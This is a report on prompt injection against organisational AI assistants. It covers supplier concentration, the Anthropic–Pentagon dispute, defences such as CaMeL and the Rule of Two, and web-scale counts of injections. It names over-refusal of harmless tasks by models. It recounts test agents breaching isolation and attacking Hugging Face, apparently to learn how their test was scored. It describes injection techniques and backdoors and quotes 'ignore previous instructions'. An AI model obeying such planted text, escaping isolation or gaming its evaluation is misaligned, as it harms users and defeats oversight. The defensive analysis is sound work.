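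Many plants have weaknesses that let an attacker in without using a language model. Greig reports that recent attacks reached hundreds of water systems in at least 12 US states. Many of the affected devices should not have been on the internet, had default passwords or none, and were not separated from the rest of the network. An attacker who can log in to a pump can switch it off directly, without manipulating a model into recommending it. Prompt injection would be more useful against a plant that has fixed these problems, where the advice staff read may be one of the few things an outsider can still influence.

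## How could reliance on a few AI suppliers turn a company's weakness into a national one?

The intruders who reached water systems in at least 12 US states needed a badly protected device at each site. If all those sites relied on the same language model, an attacker might need only one weakness to reach them all. A flaw that lets an attacker hijack one firm's assistant mainly harms that firm, but the same flaw in a model that banks, ministries and arms manufacturers all rent could harm a whole country.

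### How many organisations share a supplier

A lawsuit shows how the US government had come to depend on a single model, Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic sued the government in March 2026 over a ban on its products, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how widely officials had been using Claude. Intelligence and defence agencies had used it since 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a version for national security work, through partner companies' platforms. Defence contractors sold the government products that contained Claude or that they had built with it. When President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, at least 11 agencies and departments besides the Pentagon stopped using it or began to, including the Treasury, the Department of Veterans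 Affairs and the agency that maintains US nuclear weapons.

Dziemian and colleagues cite a 2025 survey in which 88% of organisations used AI in at least one part of their business and 62% were experimenting with agents. These figures don't show how many organisations share a supplier, but there are few suppliers. The 13 models in the Gray Swan competition came from nine companies, and the Pentagon's GenAI.mil portal offers models from three.

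The suppliers are also connected to each other. The court docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* shows that Anthropic named Google and Amazon Web Services, two of the largest cloud companies, as affiliates. Google also makes Gemini. A firm that uses Gemini and keeps Claude in reserve may be less protected than it thinks if it rents both through the same cloud. Suppliers can also share connectors. A connector built to the Model Context Protocol can serve agents from many suppliers, so a flaw in a popular one would affect them all.

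### Shared flaws and separate ones

Suppose each of *n* organisations has a probability *q* of being hijacked in a given year. The correlation between any two of them, *ρ*, is 0 if their failures are independent and 1 if they always fail together. The expected number of victims is *nq* whatever the correlation. The variance, which measures how far the actual number tends to stray from that average, is

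n q (1 − q) [1 + (n − 1) ρ].

If 100 organisations each have a 2% chance of being hijacked in a given year, the average is two victims a year. If every organisation uses a different product with unrelated flaws, the standard deviation is 1.4, and the chance of ten or more victims in one year is about 1 in 30,000. If they all use one product and share every flaw, there is a 98% chance that nobody is hijacked and a 2% chance that all 100 are. Even a correlation of 0.1 between organisations raises the standard deviation to 4.6.

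An individual firm faces the same risk whether or not other firms use its AI supplier. But the country is worse off when failures coincide, because organisations normally cover for each other. A hospital that loses its records system can send patients to a nearby hospital, unless that hospital has lost the same system.

Sharing a supplier also has advantages. A large supplier can afford better security than most of its customers, and it can repair a flaw for everyone at once, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak. If moving to one supplier cut the yearly risk from 2% to 0.2%, the average number of victims would fall from two a year to 0.2. But all 100 organisations would still fail together about once in 500 years, far more often than even ten of them would fail in the same year if each had its own supplier. Whether sharing is better overall depends on how much worse it is to lose 100 organisations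 at once than one at a time.

Real correlations are below 1 even among customers of the same supplier, because many flaws are in the software that each customer builds around the model. The flaws behind the Instagram breach and the theft at Cline were in such software, and neither would have affected another company just because it used the same model.

### Does one attack work on every model?

Organisations that use different models are less likely to fail together, unless an attack on one model also works on the others. Dziemian and colleagues call some of the competition's attack strategies "universal", but even these worked in only about half of the scenarios.

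The researchers also published 95 attacks that had succeeded against Alibaba's Qwen model but did not transfer to any closed model, meaning one whose parameters the developer keeps private. They seem to have chosen these attacks for publication because none worked on closed models, and they shared the full set only with government institutes. The 95 attacks therefore show that some attacks are specific to certain models, but not what proportion are.

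When successful attacks were rerun on other models, those that had beaten the most resistant model, Claude Opus 4.5, often worked, whereas those that had beaten Qwen never worked on Opus. An attacker who wants to reach many organisations would therefore do better to develop attacks on the most resistant model available. Attacks on content moderation also transferred unevenly. Disguised posts often fooled several models, but the strings that triggered Llama Guard 3 rarely worked on GPT-4o.

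The competition's results probably overstate how well attacks spread between real organisations. Participants could adapt a text that had worked on one model for use on another, so some attacks had in effect already been tuned on several models. The reruns also changed only the model, keeping the same inbox, tools and harmful action. A real attacker would have to learn details such as the names of a firm's tools or the identifier of a particular email. An attack that depends on such details could fail at the next firm even if both firms use the same model. A vaguer instruction, such as one to forward the latest messages, would be more likely to work at both.

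### The supplier as a target

A company that serves thousands of organisations is worth more effort to an attacker than any one of its customers. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) describes AI agents reaching Anthropic's business systems through third-party software in under 12 hours. The October article relays someone else's report, so it is weak evidence about the details. Business systems are usually the software a company uses to run itself, such as its accounts and sales records. Getting into them is very different from altering a model or reading customers' conversations. If the account is right, Anthropic's security, like that of its customers, depends partly on software bought from others.

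The harm an intruder at a supplier could do depends on how each customer uses the model. Anthropic hands Claude Gov over to the Pentagon or a main contractor. According to evidence that the government did not rebut, Anthropic cannot then alter the model, shut it down or see what staff type into it. An intruder who took over Anthropic's systems would not gain those powers either. With the ordinary commercial version, Anthropic stays involved through safeguards that monitor for harmful use in real time and sometimes intervene. An intruder who gained control of those safeguards might be able to block customers' work.

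The more plausible way into a closed military system is through the next version of the model. Anthropic cannot update a deployed Claude model like ordinary software, so it has to train a replacement. An intruder who tampered with that training could plant a backdoor that the supplier would then deliver. Cloud companies and the Pentagon test each new model before staff use it, comparing its answers with those of earlier models and of people. But such tests can easily miss a backdoor, as Hu and colleagues showed with the agents they built, and this is true of every other supplier's models too.

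### The Hugging Face break-in

Suppliers can also cause harm without any outsider attacking them. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested on their hacking skills broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be learning how OpenAI scored the test.

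For Hugging Face, this was an intrusion like any other, although nobody had hijacked the agents and so it was not an attack on a deployed model. Many organisations download models from the site, so an intruder who could replace a popular file there might reach everyone who downloaded it afterwards. The agents' apparent aim was much narrower, but the incident showed that one supplier's internal test can endanger another supplier that much of the industry relies on.

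### Why the Pentagon banned Claude

Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025, while the two were discussing adding Claude to GenAI.mil, the Pentagon asked for the right to use it "for all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law was not written for the kind of surveillance AI makes possible.

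On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or the department might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On February 27, Trump announced the government-wide ban, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Pentagon. The same day, Hegseth announced the designation, which no other American company had ever received. He also told military contractors to end all commercial activity with Anthropic, including non-military work. On March 5, the department's chief information officer gave staff 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from every system.

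Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, gave the security reasons in a four-page memorandum. He wrote that Anthropic could try to disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the department would be relying on a hostile company's system that it could not inspect. Michael later added that Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to call them in real time if it needed an exception to one of the two restrictions. Hegseth objected more broadly that no company should have a veto over military decisions.

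The two sides also disagreed about whether the government needed to go so far. According to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), the government's lawyer said the department chose the designation over a milder measure because it had to act quickly. Anthropic's lawyer replied that a department that did not trust Claude could simply stop buying it.

Michael's worry about depending on a supplier's goodwill is reasonable for any army, even with a friendly supplier, because companies change owners, policies and prices. But Anthropic's two restrictions existed only in a contract. The company had no technical means of enforcing them and could not see how the department used the model.

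### Two courts disagree

On August 27, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism and had given it no proper chance to respond beforehand. She also found that Anthropic did not meet the law's definition of a supply-chain risk, which requires a danger that an adversary will sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system.

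By then the government had retreated from its main technical argument, conceding that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings are opaque. Its only remaining argument was that it distrusted the company. Lin doubted that this distrust was genuine. The day after Hegseth signed the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic that they were "very close" to agreeing contract terms, and officials later discussed using Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Her ruling still left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

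A week later, Michael announced that Anthropic was still a designated risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). Hegseth had designated the company under two laws, and Lin had ruled on only one of the designations. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other on September 25 by two votes to one. The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and found the designation reasonable. It took seriously Hegseth's warning that overly constrained models could shut down unexpectedly and cause operations to fail. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented over whether Anthropic met the definition of a supply-chain risk.

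The courts were partly considering different dangers. Evidence that Anthropic cannot switch off a deployed model addresses the concern about remote sabotage, but a model can also refuse a request because of how its developer trained it. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial version of Claude it was using refused some prompts, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix this. The majority's concern therefore has some technical basis, but it is not specific to Anthropic, since other developers also train models to refuse certain requests. The Pentagon's own tests should also reveal many of the refusals that would matter.

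Neither dispute is over. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full Washington appeals court to rehear its case, which was still open in November, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The company argues that the decision exposes American firms to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018, though three cases are weak evidence for a forecast.

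In *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), Axios expected the government to appeal Lin's ruling in California. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's October case history mentions no such appeal. The government's earlier appeal, against a temporary order Lin made in March, was still pending then.

### From a company's loss to a country's

Stolen contractor data could turn a commercial breach into a national one. Suppose a small firm makes a part for a missile and uses a commercial assistant to search its email and drawings. A thief who hijacks the assistant gets the drawings, and the harm falls mostly on the armed forces. If 200 suppliers to the same programme use that assistant, the thief can try the same attack on all of them and combine the stolen files. Securing GenAI.mil would not protect these files, because they never pass through it.

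No one appears to have publicly reported a theft of this kind through a shared language model. EchoLeak could have exposed a contractor's files, but nobody is known to have used it. Chaillan described attacks on a contractor but said they failed.

A presidential order has already caused many organisations to lose a model at the same time. On February 27, the General Services Administration suspended all Anthropic models on USAi, its AI service for federal agencies, and the Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude. By the end of the following week, Claude was no longer available at the Treasury. The Department of Health and Human Services told employees on March 2 to "understand dependencies and identify potential alternatives", which suggests that at least some of its offices did not know what relied on Claude. No attacker is known to have taken a model away from so many public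 bodies at once. An attack would come without an announcement, so staff might have to find out which systems had failed before they could look for substitutes.

Removing an embedded model has proved slower. Michael said in June that the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move away from Anthropic-based infrastructure, according to the government technology news site MeriTalk. The 180-day deadline passed around September 1, but DefenseScoop reported later that month that the department was still preparing to move the last of its classified work by October. The government had also required Anthropic to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while it banned contractors from dealing with the company. Anthropic told the appeals court that this was a contradiction. The requirement also shows how hard it was for the department to do without the model.

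Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The department's own costs are harder to see, but they include staff time, new security tests and rebuilding whatever depended on Claude. Contractors also had to separate their Pentagon work from their other work. MeriTalk reported that, as of April, they could use Claude only for the latter. An organisation that had to abandon a model because of a security flaw would have to do the same work, probably in less than six months.

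When ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, an official told Vincent that the Pentagon now wants to prevent "AI vendor lock". With three models, staff can continue routine work if one supplier withdraws or fails, although any tools they have built around that supplier's model may need rebuilding. The extra models give less protection against hostile documents. If staff can upload a bid to whichever model they prefer, an attacker who hides an instruction in it needs only one of the three models to follow it.

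## Which defences reduce the risk, and what do they cost?

Organisations have four main kinds of defence against instructions that attackers hide in documents such as bids. They can use a model trained by its developer to ignore hidden instructions, screen documents for attacks, limit what the model can do, or have a person approve its actions. Training and screening make the model less likely to follow a hidden instruction, while limits and approval reduce the harm if it does. Offering staff a choice of models doesn't stop these attacks.

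### Training models to rank instructions

Developers train models to give some sources of instructions more authority than others. At OpenAI, the company's own system message ranks highest, followed by the developer who builds an application, the user, and finally anything a tool returns, such as a web page or document. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, describe this ranking as a way of narrowing down the acceptable answers. If B_{i−1} is the set of answers that the higher-ranking sources allow, and C_i is the set that satisfies the next source, then

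B_i = B_{i−1} ∩ C_i, or B_{i−1} if the two sets have nothing in common.

Suppose a firm tells its assistant never to send files outside the company. A user asks for a summary of a document in bullet points, and the document contains an order to email the payroll file to a stranger. The model should use bullet points, which are compatible with the firm's rule, and ignore the order, which violates it. But ranking instructions by source only settles conflicts between them, so the ranking alone gives the model no reason to refuse an instruction in a document if nobody has prohibited the action.

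Guo and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, trained a small model, GPT-5-Mini, to follow the ranking. Each training task began with a simple instruction from a high-ranking source, such as to keep a PIN secret or reply in a certain format. A second model then wrote a lower-ranking message designed to make GPT-5-Mini break the instruction, and tested and revised it several times. A short program checked GPT-5-Mini's answers and rewarded those that followed the original instruction. Some tasks contained requests that only looked forbidden, such as to reveal a password that was not confidential, so that the model would not learn to refuse everything.

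Across 16 tests, the average share of answers that obeyed the higher-ranking instruction rose from 84.1% to 94.1%. Against people who adapted their attacks, the share rose from 63.8% to 88.2%, so the attackers still succeeded about one time in eight.

The training made the model's answers somewhat less appealing. They beat those of o1, an older OpenAI model, in 71% of comparisons before the training and 66% afterwards, and the model's user preference score fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Its science and maths test results barely changed. Models can also become too suspicious. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) found that Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of 97 harmless office tasks. They suspect that it recognised a well-known test of prompt injection, in which case it might refuse less often in normal use.

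Ranking by source is also hard to apply to ordinary work. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) points out that the same email can be data in one context and an instruction in another. A request in a colleague's email is just something to report if the user wants a summary, but it becomes the task if the user tells the assistant to deal with the email. The ranks also don't match those of a real organisation. According to *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026), models learn fewer than five ranks, and it is unclear whether they could handle many more. An email from the finance director and one from a stranger may both reach the model as the output of a mail tool, which gives them the same rank.

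### Why a falling attack rate is not a guarantee

In some of the laboratories' own tests, fewer than 1% of attacks on the newest models now succeed. This is progress, but the figure covers only the attacks tested. Such tests cannot show that a trained model is as safe as a parameterised database query, however many attacks fail.

Peters-Gill and colleagues ran 949 attacks on GPT-5.5, which had no extra protection, and none succeeded. The same attacks worked 36.1% of the time on the older GPT-4.1. But zero successes in 949 attempts are statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%, which could be enough for an attacker who can keep trying.

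The 0.4% limit also applies only if the attacker uses the kinds of attack that were tested. A real attacker can look for new ones. Peters-Gill and colleagues warn against treating their result for GPT-5.5 as evidence of general resistance. Training is still worth having because it lowers the risk without any work by the firm that uses the model, but it is a poor reason to give the model wider permissions.

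### Screening documents for attacks

A detector is a program, often a language model itself, that checks whether text contains an attack. It is the easiest defence to add, because a firm can put one in front of an assistant without changing the assistant. The main drawback is false alarms.

Suppose an organisation processes 10 million documents a year, of which 100 contain attacks. Its detector catches 99% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless documents. The results are

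attacks caught: 0.99 × 100 = 99

false alarms: 0.01 × 9,999,900 = 99,999.

Only about one alert in a thousand is a real attack. At one minute per alert, checking them all would take about 1,670 hours a year, roughly one full-time job. After so many false alarms, the person doing it might well stop reading carefully. Blocking every flagged document automatically would save that work but hold up 100,000 harmless ones. For even half of the alerts to be real, the detector could wrongly flag only about one harmless document in 100,000.

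The 99% catch rate is also unlikely to last, because attackers can rewrite a text until it passes. Simon Willison reports in *New prompt injection papers* (simonw, 2025) that attackers who adapt have defeated many published defences, including ones that had stopped almost every attack in their developers' own tests. David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is especially wary of filters that look for known phrases, such as an order to ignore previous instructions, because there are endless ways to reword them. He advises buyers to distrust any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection and to prefer suppliers who can explain how their product reduces it.

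Detectors can still make attacks considerably harder. Anthropic's screening cut the success rate of Shade, an automated attacker, by more than three-quarters, although Shade eventually broke most scenarios. A firm can also make false alarms less disruptive by having its software send flagged documents to a model that has no tools. Nobody then has to read the alert immediately, and the worst result of a false alarm is that the assistant does less with that document.

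### CaMeL: planning before reading

A firm can also assume that some attacks will deceive the model, and design the system so that they do little harm. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains it with the example of a user who wants the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting.

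1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request, but not the email, and writes a short program. The program fetches the latest email, finds Bob's address in it and sends the reminder there.
2. Conventional software runs the program one line at a time.
3. When the program needs the address, the software gives the email to a "quarantined" model. This model has no tools, and the software accepts only an email address as its answer.
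4. The software labels the address as coming from the email, which is an untrusted source. The label stays attached wherever the program uses the address.
5. Before sending anything, the software checks the label and the address against the firm's policy. If the address is already on a trusted list, it sends the reminder. If not, it can ask the user.

An instruction in the email to forward the whole inbox may deceive the quarantined model, but that model cannot add a line to the program. Willison proposed separating the two models this way in 2023. A hostile email could still make the quarantined model return the attacker's address instead of Bob's, and the labels and policy checks deal with this weakness.

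Peters-Gill and colleagues tested CaMeL on teams of agents, in which one agent divides the work among several others. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time on average across five models. When every agent used CaMeL, the rate fell to 0.2%, but the agents completed much less work. In a separate test with 112 tasks about industrial equipment, CaMeL lowered the task success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Better models seem to write better plans, so this loss may keep shrinking.

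Most of the failures occurred because CaMeL has to plan before it sees any data. If a file contains something unexpected, an ordinary agent can search elsewhere, but an agent using CaMeL can only follow the paths already in its program. It therefore cannot work through a to-do list in a shared document, because the planning model must not read the text that contains the tasks. Agents that operate a screen have even more trouble, because they constantly react to what appears on it. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that a similar design kept at most 57% of the performance of larger commercial models.

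These figures don't include the effect of CaMeL's policy checks, because Peters-Gill and colleagues tested it without any policies for step 5. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, report that turning on the checks halves CaMeL's success on a set of banking tasks. Ma and Schmid (2026), in *SecureClaw*, found that an adapted version of CaMeL stopped all 629 attacks but completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. Their own design let four attacks through but completed 59 tasks, compared with 68 for an unprotected agent. They have an interest in their system doing well, and they ran their main comparison on GPT-4o-mini, a small, old model. Still, the results suggest that a firm can get most of CaMeL's protection while completing more tasks.

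CaMeL's protection also has gaps. In one demonstration, Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team of agents to send a summary of job applicants to a co-worker. An attacker had planted an instruction in the applicant database to email the applicants' details to an outsider. The coordinating agent included the summary, which contained the instruction, in its message to the agent that sends notifications. That agent treated the whole message as a request from its user and emailed the details to the outsider as well. All the successful attacks on CaMeL in the main test worked this way. When the researchers made agents pass data separately from instructions, no attacks succeeded, and the change reduced the two strongest models' performance by less than a further percentage point.

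An attacker may also be able to choose between paths that the program already contains. If a plan tells the agent to accept a web page's terms when a certain box appears, a hostile page can show that box. CaMeL's labels can also miss secret information. If a program changes a value only when a customer's balance is low, an unchanged value reveals that the balance is high, but Garby and colleagues point out that CaMeL does not label that value as secret. They designed a programming language that tracks such cases and proved mathematically that its tracking works. An agent they built with it completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL does with its policy checks turned off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

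### The Rule of Two and the NCSC's advice

CaMeL requires special software and a set of policies that somebody has to maintain. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is much simpler. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta recommends that an agent have no more than two of the following properties in one session:

- A: it reads untrustworthy text.
- B: it can reach private data or sensitive systems.
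- C: it can change something or communicate with the outside world.

If an agent needs all three properties, a person has to approve its actions, or the firm needs another reliable way to check them. The rule resembles Willison's three conditions for data theft, but property C also covers an agent that deletes or falsifies data without sending any out.

Meta gives an example of an agent for each permitted pair.

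| Properties kept | Example | What the user gives up |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | A travel assistant that searches the web and knows the user's details | Booking without confirmation, and freely opening links that the assistant has constructed |
| A and C | A research assistant that browses the web and fills in forms | Access to the user's logged-in accounts and most private information |
| B and C | A programming agent that changes a company's internal systems | Outside code and documents, unless a person has cleared them |

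An agent can sometimes switch from one pair of capabilities to another during a session. For example, it could research a subject on the web and then lose the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal files. The software must block all outgoing communication from then on, because the agent may already have read a hostile page.

The rule is easy to apply to a design, but it excludes many of the assistants that companies most want to sell. The mailbox assistant, for example, has all three properties. Meta acknowledges that the rule is also hard to apply to agents that work in the background, where nobody is available to approve their actions. The rule also does not prevent less serious harm. A travel assistant with properties A and B could still recommend a bad hotel because of text on a web page.

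David C's advice for the NCSC also assumes that a model can always be deceived. He recommends limiting the system's actions with conventional software, which does not depend on a model's judgement. He also endorses a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that reads someone's text is temporarily limited to that person's privileges. A stranger can't search a firm's files, so an assistant reading the stranger's email shouldn't be able to either.

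This rule would have stopped the payroll theft in the mailbox example. It would also stop the assistant from looking up a customer's order to answer their question, unless the software first confirmed the customer's identity and gave the assistant access to only that order. This extra work is worthwhile for many firms, because a human employee should make the same check. The rule is more restrictive when a task combines text from several people. An assistant comparing five suppliers' bids would have only the privileges that all five share, which probably do not include reading each other's prices.

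### What people catch when they approve actions

Both CaMeL and the Rule of Two sometimes leave the final decision to a person. This works only if the person is willing and able to disagree with the machine. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) studied automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated advice, in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft were friendly or hostile.

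Participants had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft in a partly obscured picture, using features such as the shape of its wings. They then usually received a recommendation, which the researchers attributed to either an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the recommendation was right.

The probability that people changed their answers after AI advice was 19% among those least familiar with AI, 29% among those moderately familiar, and 22% among those most familiar. People were also slightly more likely to switch when the researchers described the adviser as thoroughly tested. These figures include changes after both good and bad advice, so they measure reliance rather than mistakes. They suggest that people who have just started to use AI may need more supervision than those who have never used it.

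In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the answer themselves, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the researchers estimated that cadets followed it 8.3% of the time and the public 18.2%.

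The cadets had also been better at the task in practice rounds, but the difference remained after the researchers allowed for this. Military training may therefore help, although it's unclear from the study which part of it does. Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably exaggerates their distrust, because it appears to include people who had already given the right answer and so had no reason to switch.

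Even the cadets followed about one wrong recommendation in twelve, and in some ways they had an easier job than someone who approves an agent's actions. They could see the aircraft, they knew the advice might be wrong, and nobody had designed it to deceive them. They also had only ten decisions to make. Willison worries that people who have to approve actions constantly will start saying yes to everything. Meta says its rule can fail when users confirm a warning without thinking, but it gives no figure for how often this happens.

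Even careful users will accept almost all of an agent's requests, because nearly all of them are legitimate. If an agent asks for permission 50 times a day and one request in 10,000 is malicious, the user meets a malicious request about once in 200 working days, and someone who always clicks "yes" is right 99.99% of the time. How often users accept requests they should refuse is therefore a better measure of carelessness than their overall acceptance rate. A firm can measure this by occasionally inserting harmless fake attacks, as many companies already do with fake phishing emails.

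A careful reviewer who sees only the model's summary can miss an attack. The attack may have made the model leave out the important detail, and in Gray Swan's competition attacks normally had to hide what they had done from the user. Even an honest summary can be too short to reveal an attack. In Ma and Schmid's example, the summary of an invoice gives the supplier, the amount and the due date, but a reviewer also needs the bank account number to notice that someone has changed it.

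Conventional software should therefore produce the approval screen, which should show the actual request. The software also needs to ensure that only the approved action is taken. In Ma and Schmid's design, the agent can only propose an action, and a separate program carries it out. Each approval applies to one exact request, including its recipient and the version of the document. If the agent changes the recipient afterwards, the program blocks the request. This prevents changes after approval, but it doesn't help if the person approved the wrong recipient.

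### A forged invoice

Suppose a firm's procurement assistant reads suppliers' emails, matches invoices to purchase orders and pays the suppliers. An attacker sends an invoice that appears to come from a regular supplier but gives the attacker's bank account. One version of the invoice also contains a hidden instruction to skip the usual checks and pay immediately, while the other has only the false account number.

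| Defence | With a hidden order | With only a false account number | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The model usually ignores the order | Little help, because reading account numbers is part of the job | Slightly less popular answers and some needless refusals |
| Detector | It often flags the invoice | It finds no instruction to flag | Many false alarms |
| CaMeL without a payment policy | The order cannot remove a check from the plan, but the false account remains | It pays the attacker | Fewer completed tasks |
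| Payment only to accounts already on file | Software refuses the payment | Software refuses the payment | New accounts have to wait |
| Approval based on the model's summary | The reviewer may miss it | The reviewer may miss it | Staff time |
| Approval after calling the supplier | The reviewer discovers the fraud | The reviewer discovers the fraud | More staff time and some delay |

The false account number is the harder problem because it contains nothing that looks like an attack on a model. According to Garby and colleagues, one of the two injections that succeeded in CaMeL's own evaluation was a payment directed by a document, which CaMeL's developers do not count among the attacks it is meant to stop. This is reasonable, since a user who asks an assistant to pay an invoice wants it to use the invoice's details. But this exclusion means that separating plans from data is not enough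 for a firm that pays bills.

The firm can stop both versions by combining limits on the assistant with a specific human check. The payment software should pay only accounts in the firm's supplier records, and the assistant should have no permission to change those records. When an invoice gives a different account, an employee calls the supplier on a number the firm already has, not one from the invoice, and approves that exact change only if the supplier confirms it. Even an attacker who completely controls the assistant can't make it send money to an account outside those records.

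This arrangement closely follows the NCSC's advice. A supplier may submit an invoice but may not edit the firm's records or release a payment, so an assistant reading the invoice can't do those things either. It can only place the invoice in a queue, and separate software decides whether to pay. That software should not treat the assistant's login as permission to pay, because a valid credential does not establish which actions an agent may take (OpenAI, *Agent security in the enterprise*, 2026). The arrangement can also satisfy the Rule of Two without a person approving every invoice, because the check against the supplier records is another reliable way to validate a payment.

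The software also needs to compare each invoice with the amount in the purchase order itself, not with the assistant's description of it. Otherwise a dishonest supplier whose account is already on file could use a hidden instruction to get paid too much. An undo function like the one the Army wants for Project Griffin would be much less useful here, because a bank may be unable to recover the money.

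Training and detection still help by reducing the number of bad invoices that reach the queue, and they may protect the assistant's other work, such as its replies to suppliers. The payment's safety does not depend on them, but a determined criminal could still get through by taking over the supplier's phone line, or if the employee skips the call.

The added work is small if suppliers rarely change bank accounts. A firm with 2,000 suppliers, of which 5% change accounts each year, would make 100 calls a year, taking 25 hours at 15 minutes each. New suppliers need a similar check and will wait longer for their first payment. Other invoices can be paid without anyone's approval if they match an order and use an account on file.

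## Do language models make organisations less secure on balance?

A firm that pays only accounts already on file can let a language model read invoices at little extra risk. Many firms take fewer precautions. Whether a model makes one of these less careful firms less secure depends on how secure the firm was before, when employees read the invoices and could also fall for a forged one.

The argument that language models increase organisations' exposure starts with their growing use. Stein found that agents increasingly use tools that change things instead of only reading them. BriefGlance's *Vulnerability Exploitation Overtakes Stolen Credentials as Top Breach Entry Point*, a summary of an annual study by the telecoms company Verizon, also puts employees' use of unapproved AI tools at 45%, up from 15% a year earlier. A firm can't limit the permissions of an assistant it doesn't know about.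 But wider exposure does harm only if somebody exploits it, and researchers have recently begun to measure how often people try.

### Injections on the open web

Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". Nearly all the addresses came from Common Crawl's October 2025 archive. They found 31,206 matches and confirmed that 15,387 of them, on 11,722 pages, were real injections. Many of the rest were tutorials or articles about prompt injection.

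| Apparent purpose | Injections | Typical instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupt or corrupt the output | 8,894 | Return a list of random numbers |
| Protect personal data or copyright | 4,093 | Do not train on this content |
| Detect AI visitors | 3,096 | Include a certain word in the reply |
| Unclear | 2,632 | Drop the current task and do another |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | Give only a positive review |
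| Steal data | 13 | Reveal the system prompt |

The categories overlap because some injections had several purposes. Only about one page in 124,000 from Common Crawl contained an injection. About 80% of injections were in content from the site's own operator, and many of these look like attempts to annoy or repel companies that copy web pages. The first category is more harmful than its typical example suggests, because it includes 157 destructive commands, such as one to delete a database's tables.

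The researchers then gave 100 of the injected pages to 13 models in four formats and asked for a summary. Closed commercial models followed the injection in five of 800 trials (0.6%), and small open models did so in 4.2% of trials. Models followed it most often when software had reduced the page to plain text, which removes the signs that somebody hid the instruction. In that format, the small models followed it 8.0% of the time and the other groups between 2.4% and 3.4%. In six trials, a model flagged the injection but still followed it.

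Khodayari and colleagues treat their count as a lower bound. Their search phrases would miss many disguised or non-English injections, and the archive leaves out most pages behind a login. It also contains no private email, where an attacker seeking a particular firm's files would be more likely to put an injection.

Google published a similar scan in April 2026 and found mostly pranks, attempts to influence search results and instructions to keep AI away. The few attempts at theft were crude, and Google saw little sign of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. However, the number of injections it classed as malicious grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, a pace that would triple the number in a year. Google did not give the underlying counts, and if they are small, a few copied pages could account for much of the rise. Most injections are not new.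 Khodayari and colleagues found that 66% of the affected pages with an archived copy from a year earlier already contained one at that time.

### Tools for sale to criminals

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported in August that criminals were developing tools for indirect injection. The finding comes from *Notes from Underground*, which the security company Proofpoint had posted a few weeks earlier. Proofpoint's researchers found sellers on closed criminal forums offering software that hides instructions in emails, PDFs, calendar invitations and web pages, from about $150 a month.

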